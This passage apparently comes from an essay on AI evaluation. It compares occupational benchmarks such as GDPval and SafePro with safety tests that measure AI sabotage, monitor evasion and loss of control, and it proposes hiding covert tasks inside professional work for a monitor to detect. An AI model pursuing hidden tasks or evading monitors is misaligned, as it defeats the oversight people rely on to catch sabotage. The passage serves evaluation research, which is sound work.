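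Real work also provides a human standard. If graders prefer a model's report to a professional's half the time, it is fairly clear what the model has achieved. A 32% failure rate in a simulation is much harder to interpret, because nobody knows how often a skilled human saboteur would have succeeded. The rate also depends on the monitor. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4.1, an older model, and a better monitor might catch many of the cases it missed.

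Test designers could compare models with humans in some areas. For example, penetration testers could attempt the same hacking tasks as a model, with the same tools and time limit. METR came close to doing this for evading monitoring when one of its researchers played a misbehaving AI inside Anthropic. Human comparisons are expensive, and they work less well for abilities that people don't have, such as coordinating hundreds of copies of oneself.

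Graders of professional work can also take quality into account, while most safety benchmarks record only whether a model passed. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of results in two categories, such as harmful and harmless. Such a score counts a small lapse the same as a catastrophe. Only 34% state clearly which risks they cover, so readers can easily assume that a good result covers more than it does.

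Occupational suites have some of these problems too. GDPval's main result is also a simple proportion, and its tasks represent the finished product more realistically than the setting. More importantly, its advantages apply only when people use it to measure work, and it would have no construct validity as a test of whether a model can evade oversight.

SafePro, a benchmark in the survey by Li and colleagues, gives AI agents 275 professional tasks from 51 occupations and tests whether they act unsafely. Most models did so in about half of the cases or more, and instructions to be safe reduced the rate by only 5–10%. The tasks mainly involve harmful requests from users, so they measure the risk of misuse more than the risk that an AI escapes control. But SafePro shows that a benchmark covering many occupations can measure something other than the quality of the work.

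Test designers could measure capabilities relevant to loss of control by using GDPval tasks as cover for hidden ones. An agent would have to produce a set of accounts or a legal memo to a professional standard while also completing a harmless hidden task that a monitor is trying to detect. SHADE-Arena already pairs ordinary and hidden tasks, and using GDPval's tasks would add a human standard for judging the ordinary task.

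Researchers could also test whether occupational scores predict the failures that matter. They could run GDPval or JobBench on the 13 models that Huang and colleagues studied and compare the scores with the failure rates in the 400 simulated cases. If the correlation were close to 0.84, an occupational suite would be a much better warning sign than its lack of relevant tasks suggests. With only 13 models the estimate would be rough, but it would be more direct than inferring the link from the occupations a suite includes.
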